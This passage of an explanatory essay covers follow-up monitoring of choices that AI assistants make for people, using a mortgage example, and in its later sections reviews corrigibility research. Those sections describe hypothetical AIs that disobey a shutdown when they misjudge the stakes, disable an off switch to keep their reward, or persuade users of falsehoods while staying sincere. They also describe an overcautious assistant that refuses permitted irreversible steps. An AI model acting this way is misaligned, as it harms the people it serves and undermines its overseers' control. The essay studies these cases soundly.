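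People could follow up on the choices they hand to an AI assistant in much the same way. A single household can do part of this, but most of the learning requires thousands of records.

### What to write down on the day

The record has to exist before anyone knows the result. For the mortgage it might look like this, with invented forecasts and limits:

| Entry | Mortgage record |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Name and version of the model |
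| Options considered | 3% for 36 months, then 8%; a steady 5%; a credit union's offer, rejected for costing $20 a month more |
| Value assumed | Low payments for three years matter more than certainty about keeping the home |
| Basis for this | Guessed from "keep my monthly costs down"; the assistant did not ask |
| Expected result | 90% chance that the borrower switches loans by month 36; 1% chance of arrears by month 48 |
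| Review dates | Months 12, 24, 30 and 48 |
| Sources for the review | The lender's payment records, quotes from other lenders, an interview by a person |
| Trigger for this household | Debt above 85% of the home's value |
| Trigger for the developer | More than 1.5% of all such households in arrears by month 48 |

The most useful entry is the value the assistant assumed. A borrower who reads it on the day of signing may object immediately, so nobody has to wait 36 months. The entry also guards against hindsight bias, because a borrower who later loses their home can check what they agreed to.

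An assistant's stated reason may have had little to do with how it chose, so the borrower should confirm or correct the entry in their own words and keep a copy that the assistant can't edit. The entry should also list the rejected options, because later bills wouldn't show the credit union's offer.

The expected result needs a number and a date. Hardly any result could contradict "The borrower should be able to switch later." If the assistant instead gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 90% chance of switching by month 36, about 900 should have switched by then. If only 600 have, its forecasts are too optimistic.

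### A check while the borrower can still switch

Suppose the home starts out worth $300,000, and other lenders refuse anyone who owes more than 90% of their home's value. By month 30 the borrower owes about $236,700, so the home could lose 12% of its value before those lenders turned the borrower away. The trigger in the record is set at 85%, so it goes off after a 7% fall, which leaves some time to apply for another loan. The earlier reviews are there because prices may fall sooner, as they did for many American borrowers after 2006.

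The check in month 30 relies on an early proxy, the borrower's chance of getting another loan. Anyone with a calendar can do it, without statistics or data from other households. It is probably more useful to a single borrower than the rest of the scheme combined, but it can't detect a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Measuring the result and finding a fair comparison

In month 48, someone looks up whether the borrower has missed payments. The lender's records are a good source because the assistant has no way to influence them. A person should separately ask the borrower whether the loan suited them, for example with "Would you choose this loan again?" If the assistant ran the survey and its developer trained it on the answers, it could learn to ask in month 30, when the borrower was still pleased.

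Arrears could also rise because of a recession, so the reviewer needs to know what happened to similar households with other loans. Similar households are hard to find, because people who ask for low payments may already be short of money. Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music service, that varied how many adverts people heard. Researchers compared its results with estimates from several methods that don't rely on random assignment. Those estimates were often biased, and some had the wrong sign.

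Random assignment would solve this, but few people would accept a randomly chosen mortgage unless the assistant rated two loans about equally and they were happy with either. The results would then apply only to these near-ties, where the choice matters least.

For value-inference errors, a better option is to randomise which borrowers the assistant asks about their preferences. Before choosing a loan, the assistant asks a random half of the borrowers how they would feel about a payment that rises in month 37, and guesses for the other half. Nobody gets a random loan, and the extra question takes a minute. If the borrowers it asked are less likely to regret their loans four years later, the guesses were probably worse than the answers. The difference may partly arise because people regret a choice less when they were consulted, so the reviewer should also look at arrears and repossessions.

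A comparison group can also disappear if nearly everybody in a town uses the same assistant, because few similar households will have loans that the assistant didn't choose. A developer can avoid this by keeping some users on the previous version for a while, but only if the developer has no strong reason to think that version is worse.

### How many households it takes

Suppose 1% of households fall into arrears with ordinary loans, and the assistant's choices raise this to 2%. The number of households needed in each group to detect the difference is about

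n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are really equal. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing the difference when it is real. Putting in 0.01 and 0.02 gives

n = 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

so the comparison takes about 4,600 households in total. The number depends heavily on how rare the harm is and how much the assistant changes it:

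| Rates to tell apart | Households in each group |
|---|---|
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |

A single household learns very little about these rates from its own loan. Suppose a borrower thinks it equally likely that 1% or 2% of the loans the assistant chooses fail. If their own loan turns out well, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 49.7%. If it fails, the probability rises to 67%, but a single failure is still weak evidence, and it arrives after the borrower has been harmed.

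Regret is much easier to study than arrears because it is more common. If 20% of borrowers regret a loan the assistant chose by guessing what they wanted and 10% regret one it chose after asking them, 200 households in each group are enough to detect the difference. A company that uses an assistant to pick pension plans for its staff could reach that number by itself, while a family could not.

Comparing results with the assistant's own forecasts also takes fewer cases. With the same error rates, a developer needs only about 980 households, and no comparison group, to detect that the true rate is 2% when the assistant has forecast 1%. But a recession would make the forecasts look as bad as a fault in the assistant would, so a mismatch works better as a reason to investigate than as proof of a fault.

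Even if none of 2,300 households came to harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 1 in 770, according to the rule of three that drug regulators use.

### Deciding in advance what counts as bad

People argued for years over whether the evidence against rofecoxib and payment protection insurance was strong enough. Choosing a trigger at the start settles part of such an argument before anyone has a stake in the answer. The developer's trigger of 1.5% is reached when 35 or more households in a pool of 2,300 are in arrears. If the true arrears rate is 1%, about one pool in 100 will reach the trigger by chance. If the true rate is 2%, about 4% of pools will not reach it.

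These figures hold only if the reviewer tests the data once, in month 48. A reviewer who tests repeatedly as the data grow, and acts on the first significant result, will get many more false alarms. Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated in 1969 that a 5% risk of a false alarm rises to about 14% with five tests and 19% with ten. A developer who wants to check every few months needs a stricter threshold for each check.

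The record should also say who will respond to an alarm and how. Marcus Schabacker of the nonprofit ECRI similarly advised buyers of AI medical devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). For the mortgage assistant, a sensible first response might be to have it ask the borrower a direct question before recommending that type of loan. This does little harm if the alarm is false, so the developer can use a sensitive trigger. Withdrawing the assistant would require much stronger evidence.

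### Privacy, lost participants and cost

A record of a borrower's fears is more sensitive than a record of the loan itself. A lender who learned that a borrower would pay almost anything to keep their home could charge them more. Privacy also limits what developers can learn about their own assistants. Sharma and colleagues cite it as their reason for studying Claude conversations only one at a time.

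European data-protection law lets companies keep personal data only as long as a stated purpose requires. A review date helps because it gives both the purpose and the day of deletion. Particularly sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, are harder to keep. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), developers who use such data to correct bias must delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Developers who believe they fixed a bias in month 6 might therefore have no such data left to check the fix in month 48.

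An outside body could hold the names and match them with lenders' records. It would send the developer only totals, broken down by model version, type of loan, whether the assistant had asked, and result. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because somebody must still be able to identify each household until the last review. The developer also couldn't warn anyone directly, so the outside body would have to pass on its warnings.

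People who are harmed are often the hardest to reach later. Suppose 46 of 2,300 households (2%) are in arrears, but only half of those answer a survey, compared with 80% of the others. The survey would find 23 households in arrears among 1,826 replies, or 1.3%, which is below the trigger. Lenders' records avoid this problem because they include people who have moved or stopped using the assistant. But the records don't show regret, so anyone measuring it has to keep trying to reach the people who stopped answering.

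If an interview costs $50, following 4,600 households costs $230,000. For an assistant that arranges 120,000 loans a year, this is about $2 for each loan in a year. For a developer who arranges 1,000 loans a year, it is $230, and finding enough borrowers would take more than four years. Small developers would have to pool their records, which requires a common format and some willingness to show competitors their mistakes.

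Waiting has drawbacks too, but some companies accept them. According to Sigerson and colleagues, at least seven online platforms have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more. The effects Pandora measured after a year could be more than double those at two months, which suggests that some long experiments are worth the wait.

### When the model has been replaced

By month 48, the assistant that chose the loan is probably no longer in use. The results are still useful because the people it advised may still need help. The results are also evidence about borrowers. If many of them regret low introductory payments, the developer of any later assistant would want to know, even if that assistant shares no code with the old one.

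The results are more informative about the current assistant if it would make the same choices, which a developer who has kept the original requests can check in a day. Suppose the developer gives the new version 2,300 old requests, along with the offers available then, and it picks the same loan in 1,610 of them. The developer knows how that choice turned out for those households, but not how the new version's choices would have turned out for the other 690, because nobody took those loans. The new version might have avoided the bad loans or picked worse ones.

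An assistant's old mistakes about what users value make especially good tests. If a borrower wrote in month 48 that the assistant had misjudged how much they cared about the home, and the original record supports this, the developer can give a new version the same request and check what it assumes about that borrower. Feedback that took four years to collect then becomes a test the developer can run on every later version before release. Developers would have to keep some of these cases out of training, or a new version might learn the answers without getting better at understanding people.

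This has limits, because borrowers may phrase their requests differently in four years and will face different interest rates. An assistant that asks questions is also hard to test on old conversations, because nobody knows how the borrower would have answered.

Replacing an assistant frequently makes the sample-size problem worse. If a developer releases a new version every six months and wants to judge each one separately, it needs 2,300 households per version. An assistant that arranges 10,000 loans a month reaches that number within a week. One that arranges 100 a month reaches 600 before the next version arrives, so its developer would have to assume that consecutive versions behave alike. The developer can check that assumption by replaying old requests.

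### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the main monitoring arrangements requires a developer to follow the same users for years and record how their lives turned out.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in employment, education and access to essential services. The current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 72*, requires developers to collect and analyse data on how these systems perform "throughout their lifetime", meaning the lifetime of the system rather than the user. The purpose is to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements, for instance on accuracy and human oversight, so a developer could comply without contacting any borrowers in month 48.

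The rule also might not apply to the mortgage assistant. The Act counts systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which covers a bank's model for deciding whom to lend to, but probably not an assistant that picks a loan for the borrower.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026. However, the July 2026 regulation postponed both the requirements that developers must monitor compliance with and the rules on which systems count as high-risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, these now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers have little to monitor until then, so December 2027 is the more realistic start for most of them.

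Much of the supporting material is missing as well. The Commission can no longer impose a binding template for monitoring plans, a change the regulation presents as giving developers more flexibility. It must publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared. Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly, but many assistants are updated often and may not stay exempt for long.

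The regulation lets the EU's AI Office order a company to keep all the data needed for an investigation, which would help with late harms. The office supervises many assistants whose developer also made the underlying model. But the office's powers expire five years after an infringement, or five years after a continuing one stops. If the infringement were an assistant's single choice of a faulty loan, and people needed 48 months to trace the loan to the assistant, the office would have only 12 months left.

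Developers of high-risk systems must also report serious incidents under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act. The European Commission wants these reports to fit with international efforts such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents mostly from news coverage. Both the reports and the monitor cover individual events. A repossession in month 50 that follows the contract would hardly count as a malfunction, and newspapers seldom report repossessions.

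American rules for AI medical devices include more of the scheme. The FDA can approve in advance a manufacturer's plan for changing a device. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that such plans should describe how often the device will be monitored in real use, what triggers a response and how to return to an earlier version. A new version or model also needs a new identifier, which would let investigators sort results by version. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that the guidance on these plans is not binding.

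In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the FDA planned to finalize its draft guidance on monitoring devices in general. The FDA has also asked the public which indicators and timeframes to use and how to include patients' outcomes, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. In August 2026, the agency asked similar questions about devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

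Very few manufacturers of AI medical devices have measured what happens to patients even once. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and three had been tested on outcomes such as death, illness or return to hospital. Developers of general assistants are unlikely to be doing better, because medicine has registries, health records and a habit of looking for late harm, while these developers have no comparable duty to look for it.

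### Paying the provider later

Sellers of payment protection insurance earned their commission long before customers discovered that the policy was useless. Someone who delegates choices to an AI assistant could hold back part of the provider's fee until the results are known. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, work out how long to delay pay. Waiting longer provides more evidence of how well someone did the work, but people value delayed pay less.

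Suppose it costs the provider $20 per loan to find out carefully what the borrower wants, and this care cuts arrears by month 48 from 2% to 1%. The borrower promises a payment b if the loan is not in arrears by then. A careful provider receives it 99% of the time and a careless one 98%, so care is worthwhile only if

0.99b − 20 ≥ 0.98b

which means b must be at least $2,000. That is absurdly expensive for $20 of effort, because a single loan reveals so little about how carefully the provider worked.

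Pooling also helps here. Suppose 2,300 borrowers jointly promise one payment if fewer than 35 of them are in arrears by month 48. A careful provider earns it about 99% of the time and a careless one about 4%. Care costs the provider $46,000 in total, so a payment of about $48,400, or $21 per borrower, is enough to justify it.

Those figures assume the provider takes care with either every loan or none. A provider that skimped on 500 of the loans would save $10,000 and lose only about $4,800 in expected payment, so a real contract would have to pay more or use several thresholds. This is somewhat easier with software than with human brokers, because the same program handles every loan.

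Waiting also adds to the cost. If the provider needs a return of 12% a year and the borrowers could earn 4% on their money, delaying a payment by four years makes it about 35% more expensive, and delaying it by ten years roughly doubles its cost. Moving the payment from month 1 to month 30 gains nothing, since the loans of careful and careless providers look the same throughout that period. Waiting until month 48 provides useful information, but waiting until month 120 probably adds too little to justify the extra cost. Hoffmann and his co-authors show that if both sides are indifferent to risk and the provider can't lose more than its pay, the best contract needs at most two payment dates.

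Laws that make everyone wait for payment can do harm. In a later paper on bankers' pay, *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022), the same three economists find that very strict deferral rules leave managers with less reason to be careful, because employers change the rest of the contract in response. Small providers might also be unable to wait four years for their money, which would favour large ones.

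Deferred pay also gives the provider a reason to improve whatever the contract measures. A provider paid for avoiding arrears could turn away borrowers with unstable incomes, or recommend the steady loan to everyone, including people who would prefer three years of low payments. The contract could instead base pay on the borrower's answer in month 48, but then the provider would gain by influencing that answer.

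German law already requires sellers of life insurance to pay back part of their commission if the customer cancels within five years. This discourages them from selling policies that people soon regret. But if a customer never realises that the policy doesn't suit them, they go on paying and the seller keeps the whole commission.

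## Choices that cannot wait for feedback

Records and deferred pay mostly help the next customer. They help the current customer only if the harm appears while that person can still reverse the choice, and often it appears too late. Someone who cashes in a pension at 60 may run short of money at 80. Even the mortgage may become impossible to reverse before the payment rises, if house prices fall.

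### What a way back is worth

Economists studied this problem in the 1970s, mostly for decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop land that nobody could later restore. People who leave the land alone can still build on it once they know more, so Arrow and Fisher credited waiting with the value of what people might learn. Economists call this quasi-option value, or often just option value. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

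Suppose an assistant can take a step that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 200 otherwise. The average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11, so it is better to decline and get 0. If the assistant could first find out which case it was in, it would act only in the good one, which would raise its average from 0 to 0.9 × 10 = 9.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, work through a two-period version. Developing now brings a benefit B in the first period. In the second, it brings a gain g with probability p or a loss l with probability 1 − p. The average is

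B + pg − (1 − p)l

Someone who waits gives up B, learns which case is true and develops only in the good one, for an average of pg. Waiting is therefore better when (1 − p)l is larger than B. The size of g makes no difference, because a person who waits still gets it. Fisher and Hanemann stress that this doesn't rule out irreversible actions, since it is right to go ahead at once if B is large enough.

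When waiting isn't possible, a person can sometimes buy a reversible version of the same choice. Suppose it costs 3 more and cuts the loss from 200 to 20, as long as the harm appears before the window closes:

| Choice | Average result |
|---|---|
| Decline | 0 |
| Commit irreversibly | −11 |
| Reversible version, harm appears in time | +4 |
| Reversible version, harm appears too late | −14 |

In the last row the buyer pays the extra 3 and still loses 200. If the harm appears in time in a fraction r of the bad cases, the reversible version averages −14 + 18r. That is better than the irreversible version if r is above 1/6, but better than declining only if r is above 78%. So a right to cancel can be worth its price even when the deal is bad overall. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) describes a principle of paying a premium to stay flexible while new information comes in.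 Here the premium should be at most 18r, which is zero if the harm always appears too late.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that waiting also has no value if nobody learns anything from it. People can learn some facts only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the Californian coast. Only drilling can show how much there is, which strengthens the case for drilling a few wells. A borrower can learn about interest rates by waiting, but not what the later payment would feel like. They could learn that safely by setting aside $1,764 a month for a while before signing, though they still wouldn't know what it is like to lose a house.

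There is little evidence on how much option value matters in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified keeping more of them. But this effect mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Similarly, an assistant that has misjudged what someone wants may gain less from waiting than from finding out what they want.

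### Collingridge's dilemma

These calculations assume that somebody knows which harm to look for and roughly when it will appear. David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in 1980 that people usually don't know this about a new technology. The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes his summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Collingridge added that by the time people can see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow.

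Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict what cars would do to the air or to society. Now the effects are obvious, but changing course is hard because so many other things depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that people with an interest in keeping a technology obstruct efforts to control it. Similarly, a family that has paid $1,054 a month on its mortgage for three years may have taken on a car loan that it can't afford alongside a larger mortgage payment.

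Collingridge thought better prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He called such decisions corrigible, 35 years before Soares and colleagues used the word for AI. He meant that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little harm and the harm is easy to undo. An assistant that obeys every correction can still make a decision that is hardly corrigible in this sense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list other remedies he proposed, such as keeping several options available and choosing technology that still performs well when people make mistakes. A developer might follow this advice by building an assistant that doesn't steer every customer towards the same type of loan.

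Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that people can't decide how much to spend on it without estimating how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. That is the kind of prediction Collingridge had ruled out. In the example above, paying 3 for a way back makes sense when one case in ten loses 200, but it is a waste if nothing can go wrong. Collingridge's answer was that people can judge how flexible a system is without predicting what will happen to it. Croy replies that keeping options open is worth little unless people will want some of them. He thinks that for most technologies, what people know falls somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For instance, the effects of the electric car in 1990 were much easier to forecast than those of the car in 1908.

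This objection seems right, and it means that even a strategy of correcting mistakes later depends on some foresight.

### Whether an assistant can predict the objection

An assistant that can't wait for its principal to object could try to predict the objection. Christiano's case for correctable assistants relies partly on such predictions. In *Corrigibility*, he argues that agents will get better at them as they become more capable, and that people will see plenty of evidence of this well before AI is superintelligent.

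In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) doubts that there is always a settled preference to predict. He imagines a valet whose ageing employer wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good. Whatever the valet tells him will shape what he ends up wanting.

Christiano replied in the comments that people could ask an AI what it was trying to achieve and follow up with related questions. An AI that was manipulating them would then have to keep up an elaborate set of lies. Armstrong answered that it is easy to mislead someone with true statements.

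Wei Dai, another participant, described an AI that never lies or hides its purpose but has a skewed understanding of moral philosophy. It offers to explain the arguments for some view and answers every question truthfully, but persuades the user of something false. The user could not discover the problem by asking questions, because the AI is sincere. Wei Dai worried that small errors about how people want their values to develop could "snowball", and that corrigibility would do nothing to reverse this.

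Christiano said that an AI can follow this reasoning and so be careful about irreversible commitments, as people would be. He thought that if a moral question needs a quick answer, there is a risk of error with or without AI. Wei Dai wasn't sure that being careful about values would work if everything else was advancing very fast. He wanted an AI to be at least as good at working out values as it is at science and persuasion.

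The two disagreed more about priorities than about facts. Christiano accepted that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems but considered them significantly less urgent. He also described a more general problem behind them, that AI's advantage over people may be larger on tasks with rapid feedback than on tasks without it. If so, an assistant's foresight will probably be weakest for choices with delayed consequences, where people need it most.

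### Knowing what will happen and knowing that it matters

An assistant that is mistaken about someone's values can also mispredict what they would object to, because predicting an objection means knowing both what will happen and whether the person would mind. Wei Dai, who was writing about how people's values change over time, did not make this claim.

Greater intelligence helps an assistant a lot in forecasting consequences, but less in judging what matters to a particular borrower if nobody has given it the relevant information.

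Suppose nine in ten people who ask for low monthly costs would gain 10 from the risky loan, while for the tenth it is worth −200. The assistant can ask a question that reveals which kind of person it is dealing with, at a cost of 1 in time and annoyance. If it asks everyone and arranges the loan only for those it suits, the average is 9 − 1 = 8. If it never asks, the average is −11. Asking is worthwhile whenever

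(chance that the loan is wrong for this person) × (size of the loss) > (cost of asking)

With a loss of 200, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure that no one will be harmed. It would ask even if it thought only one person in 100 would be harmed, so a mistake about the odds does little damage.

A mistake about the size of the loss is more dangerous. If the assistant values the tenth person's loss of the house at only 5, it expects an average of 8.5 from not asking and 8 from asking. So it doesn't ask, and the true average is −11.

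Developers can partly avoid this by making caution depend on mostly factual questions. The assistant can read contracts and lenders' rules to judge whether the chance to reverse a decision is likely to end before the consequences appear. If it asks the borrower whenever that is likely, it doesn't need to know how much this borrower cares about the house. It does need a rough idea of which irreversible things matter, since some, such as eating lunch, don't. But almost anyone would mind losing their home, and Christiano's argument is strongest for objections that nearly everybody shares. It is weaker for unusual preferences, such as a borrower's wish to pay more for a loan from a credit union.

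An assistant can also be uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an imaginary AI that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. A mortgage assistant with the same fault might ask which day of the month the borrower would like to pay, but not whether the loan suits them.

### When an assistant questions the correction

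Some researchers have tried to derive an assistant's obedience from its uncertainty about what people want. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines the best-known attempt, the off-switch game. A human and an AI share a goal, but only the human knows exactly what it is. The AI can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide. With the numbers used above, acting gives an average of −11 and switching off gives 0. If the human never makes mistakes, proposing gives 10 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, for an average of 9. Like Arrow and Fisher's planner, who waits, the AI defers to the human so that it can learn something before committing.

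The result depends on the game having only one round, the human being rational, and feedback taking no time or effort. With more rounds, an AI told to switch off may stay on because it might still find a better action to propose. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "off" solves this. If feedback takes time or effort, the AI will sometimes act without asking. If the human sometimes says "off" by mistake, the AI may rely on its own judgment instead.

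Suppose the human says "off" in every bad case and also, by mistake, in 10% of the good ones. After hearing "off", the AI should estimate the probability that the action was good as 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10), or about 47%. If it knows that the loss would be 200, it obeys, because acting would lose about 101 on average. If it thinks the loss would be only 5, it acts anyway, because acting seems to gain about 2. A mistake about values can therefore make this kind of AI less obedient as well as less likely to ask.

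Delayed harm adds another difficulty because the human's mistakes are no longer random. A borrower who hasn't thought about month 37 will approve the loan even in the bad case. Proposing the loan then averages −11, the same as acting without permission.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* finds that the disobedient agents usually fail in fairly safe ways. They tend to pause or wait for more information, and rarely carry out the plan the human rejected.

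*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to make an AI accept correction without relying on the human to be rational. Suppose an AI gets a reward of 10 for finishing a task and can disable its off switch by giving up 1. If it expects someone to stop it, it will disable the switch. Hudson first lets the AI reject corrections without losing any reward, so that it has no reason to disable the switch. Each action is then scored by the reward it would have earned if the AI had rejected all corrections, plus a small bonus for accepting them. The AI now scores highest, at slightly more than 10, by leaving the switch alone and accepting corrections. The method worked in two experiments in simple grid worlds. However, it doesn't make an AI keep people informed, which Hudson leaves to the goal the developer starts with. An assistant built this way might not warn the borrower in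 month 1, though it would accept their correction in month 37.

### A deliberately cautious assistant

Max Harms thinks that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. He illustrates this with short stories about an imaginary AI called Cora and its principal, Prince. When Cora finds a candle burning in an empty room, it blows the candle out and tells Prince, because he can relight the candle but can't recover the burned wax. On a trip to buy bread, Cora overhears that Prince can't eat gluten. It buys ordinary bread anyway, because that is the straightforward reading of his order and the shop accepts returns. The choice is safe if Prince reads the label before he eats any.

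Harms also gives a numerical example. An action is worth 100 to the principal, but there is a 40% chance of an irreversible mistake that would make it worth −100. There is no time to ask, and the opportunity won't come again. The average value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, so an assistant that simply served the principal's preferences would go ahead. Harms's corrigible agent does nothing unless the principal has already ordered the action and confirmed that they understand the risk.

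A better justification for this refusal than option value is that the assistant's own estimates may be wrong. A mortgage assistant that put the harm of losing a home at only 5 would go ahead if it trusted its calculation. Cora would stop because the step is irreversible, so its caution doesn't depend on getting that figure right. Option value can't justify the refusal, because nobody learns anything from it.

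Harms's stories also show where this caution fails. Prince used to exercise and spend time outdoors, but he gradually stops as Cora takes over his physical chores. Taking over any one chore is harmless, so Cora doesn't consider the overall pattern, and mentions it only after he has become less happy and less healthy. A rule about irreversible steps doesn't help here because no single step is irreversible. Christiano gives a similar warning in *Low stakes alignment* about a situation that deteriorates "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

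Harms told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had tested his proposal. He has also abandoned his mathematical definition of the goal after realising that it would reward an AI for ruining the world, and he has become more pessimistic about improving a roughly corrigible AI step by step. Developers can't safely run a very powerful AI to see whether a fault is really gone, the way a mechanic can test-drive a car after silencing a noisy engine. Harms therefore thinks they need a good theory of what to look for.

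### What caution costs

An assistant that refused every irreversible step would often do more harm than good. If a step gains 10 when it goes well and loses 200 when it goes wrong, refusing is the right policy only if more than about 1 case in 21 goes wrong. An assistant that steered everyone to the steady mortgage would protect the people who would hate to lose their homes. But a couple who understand the risk and expect much higher salaries in two years would spend three years paying nearly $290 a month more than they wanted to.

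*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting can reduce the benefits of a good action or miss the opportunity altogether. While the borrower thinks about which loan to take, the seller may accept another offer. Doing nothing can also have irreversible effects. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids spending money that can't be recovered, but it also allows permanent warming.

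Questions use up people's attention too. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion, and is so annoying that it is practically useless. An assistant that asked its principal about 50 small choices a day would ask more than 18,000 questions a year, and the principal would soon approve them without reading them. The assistant would do better to save its questions for choices that could do serious harm after the reversal window has closed.

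The question also has to describe the consequence. Almost everyone will say yes to "Would you like the loan with the lowest payment?" Asking "Could you pay $1,764 a month from month 37 if no other lender would take you?" gives the borrower a chance to object while it can still make a difference. They may misjudge how they will feel in three years, but they will at least be thinking about the payment they could face then.

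An assistant's questions cannot bring up a harm that neither it nor the principal has thought of. If such a harm also appears too late to undo, the only protection left is to commit less at a time. Someone who cashes in a quarter of their pension at 60 may still regret it at 80, but they will have kept the other three quarters.
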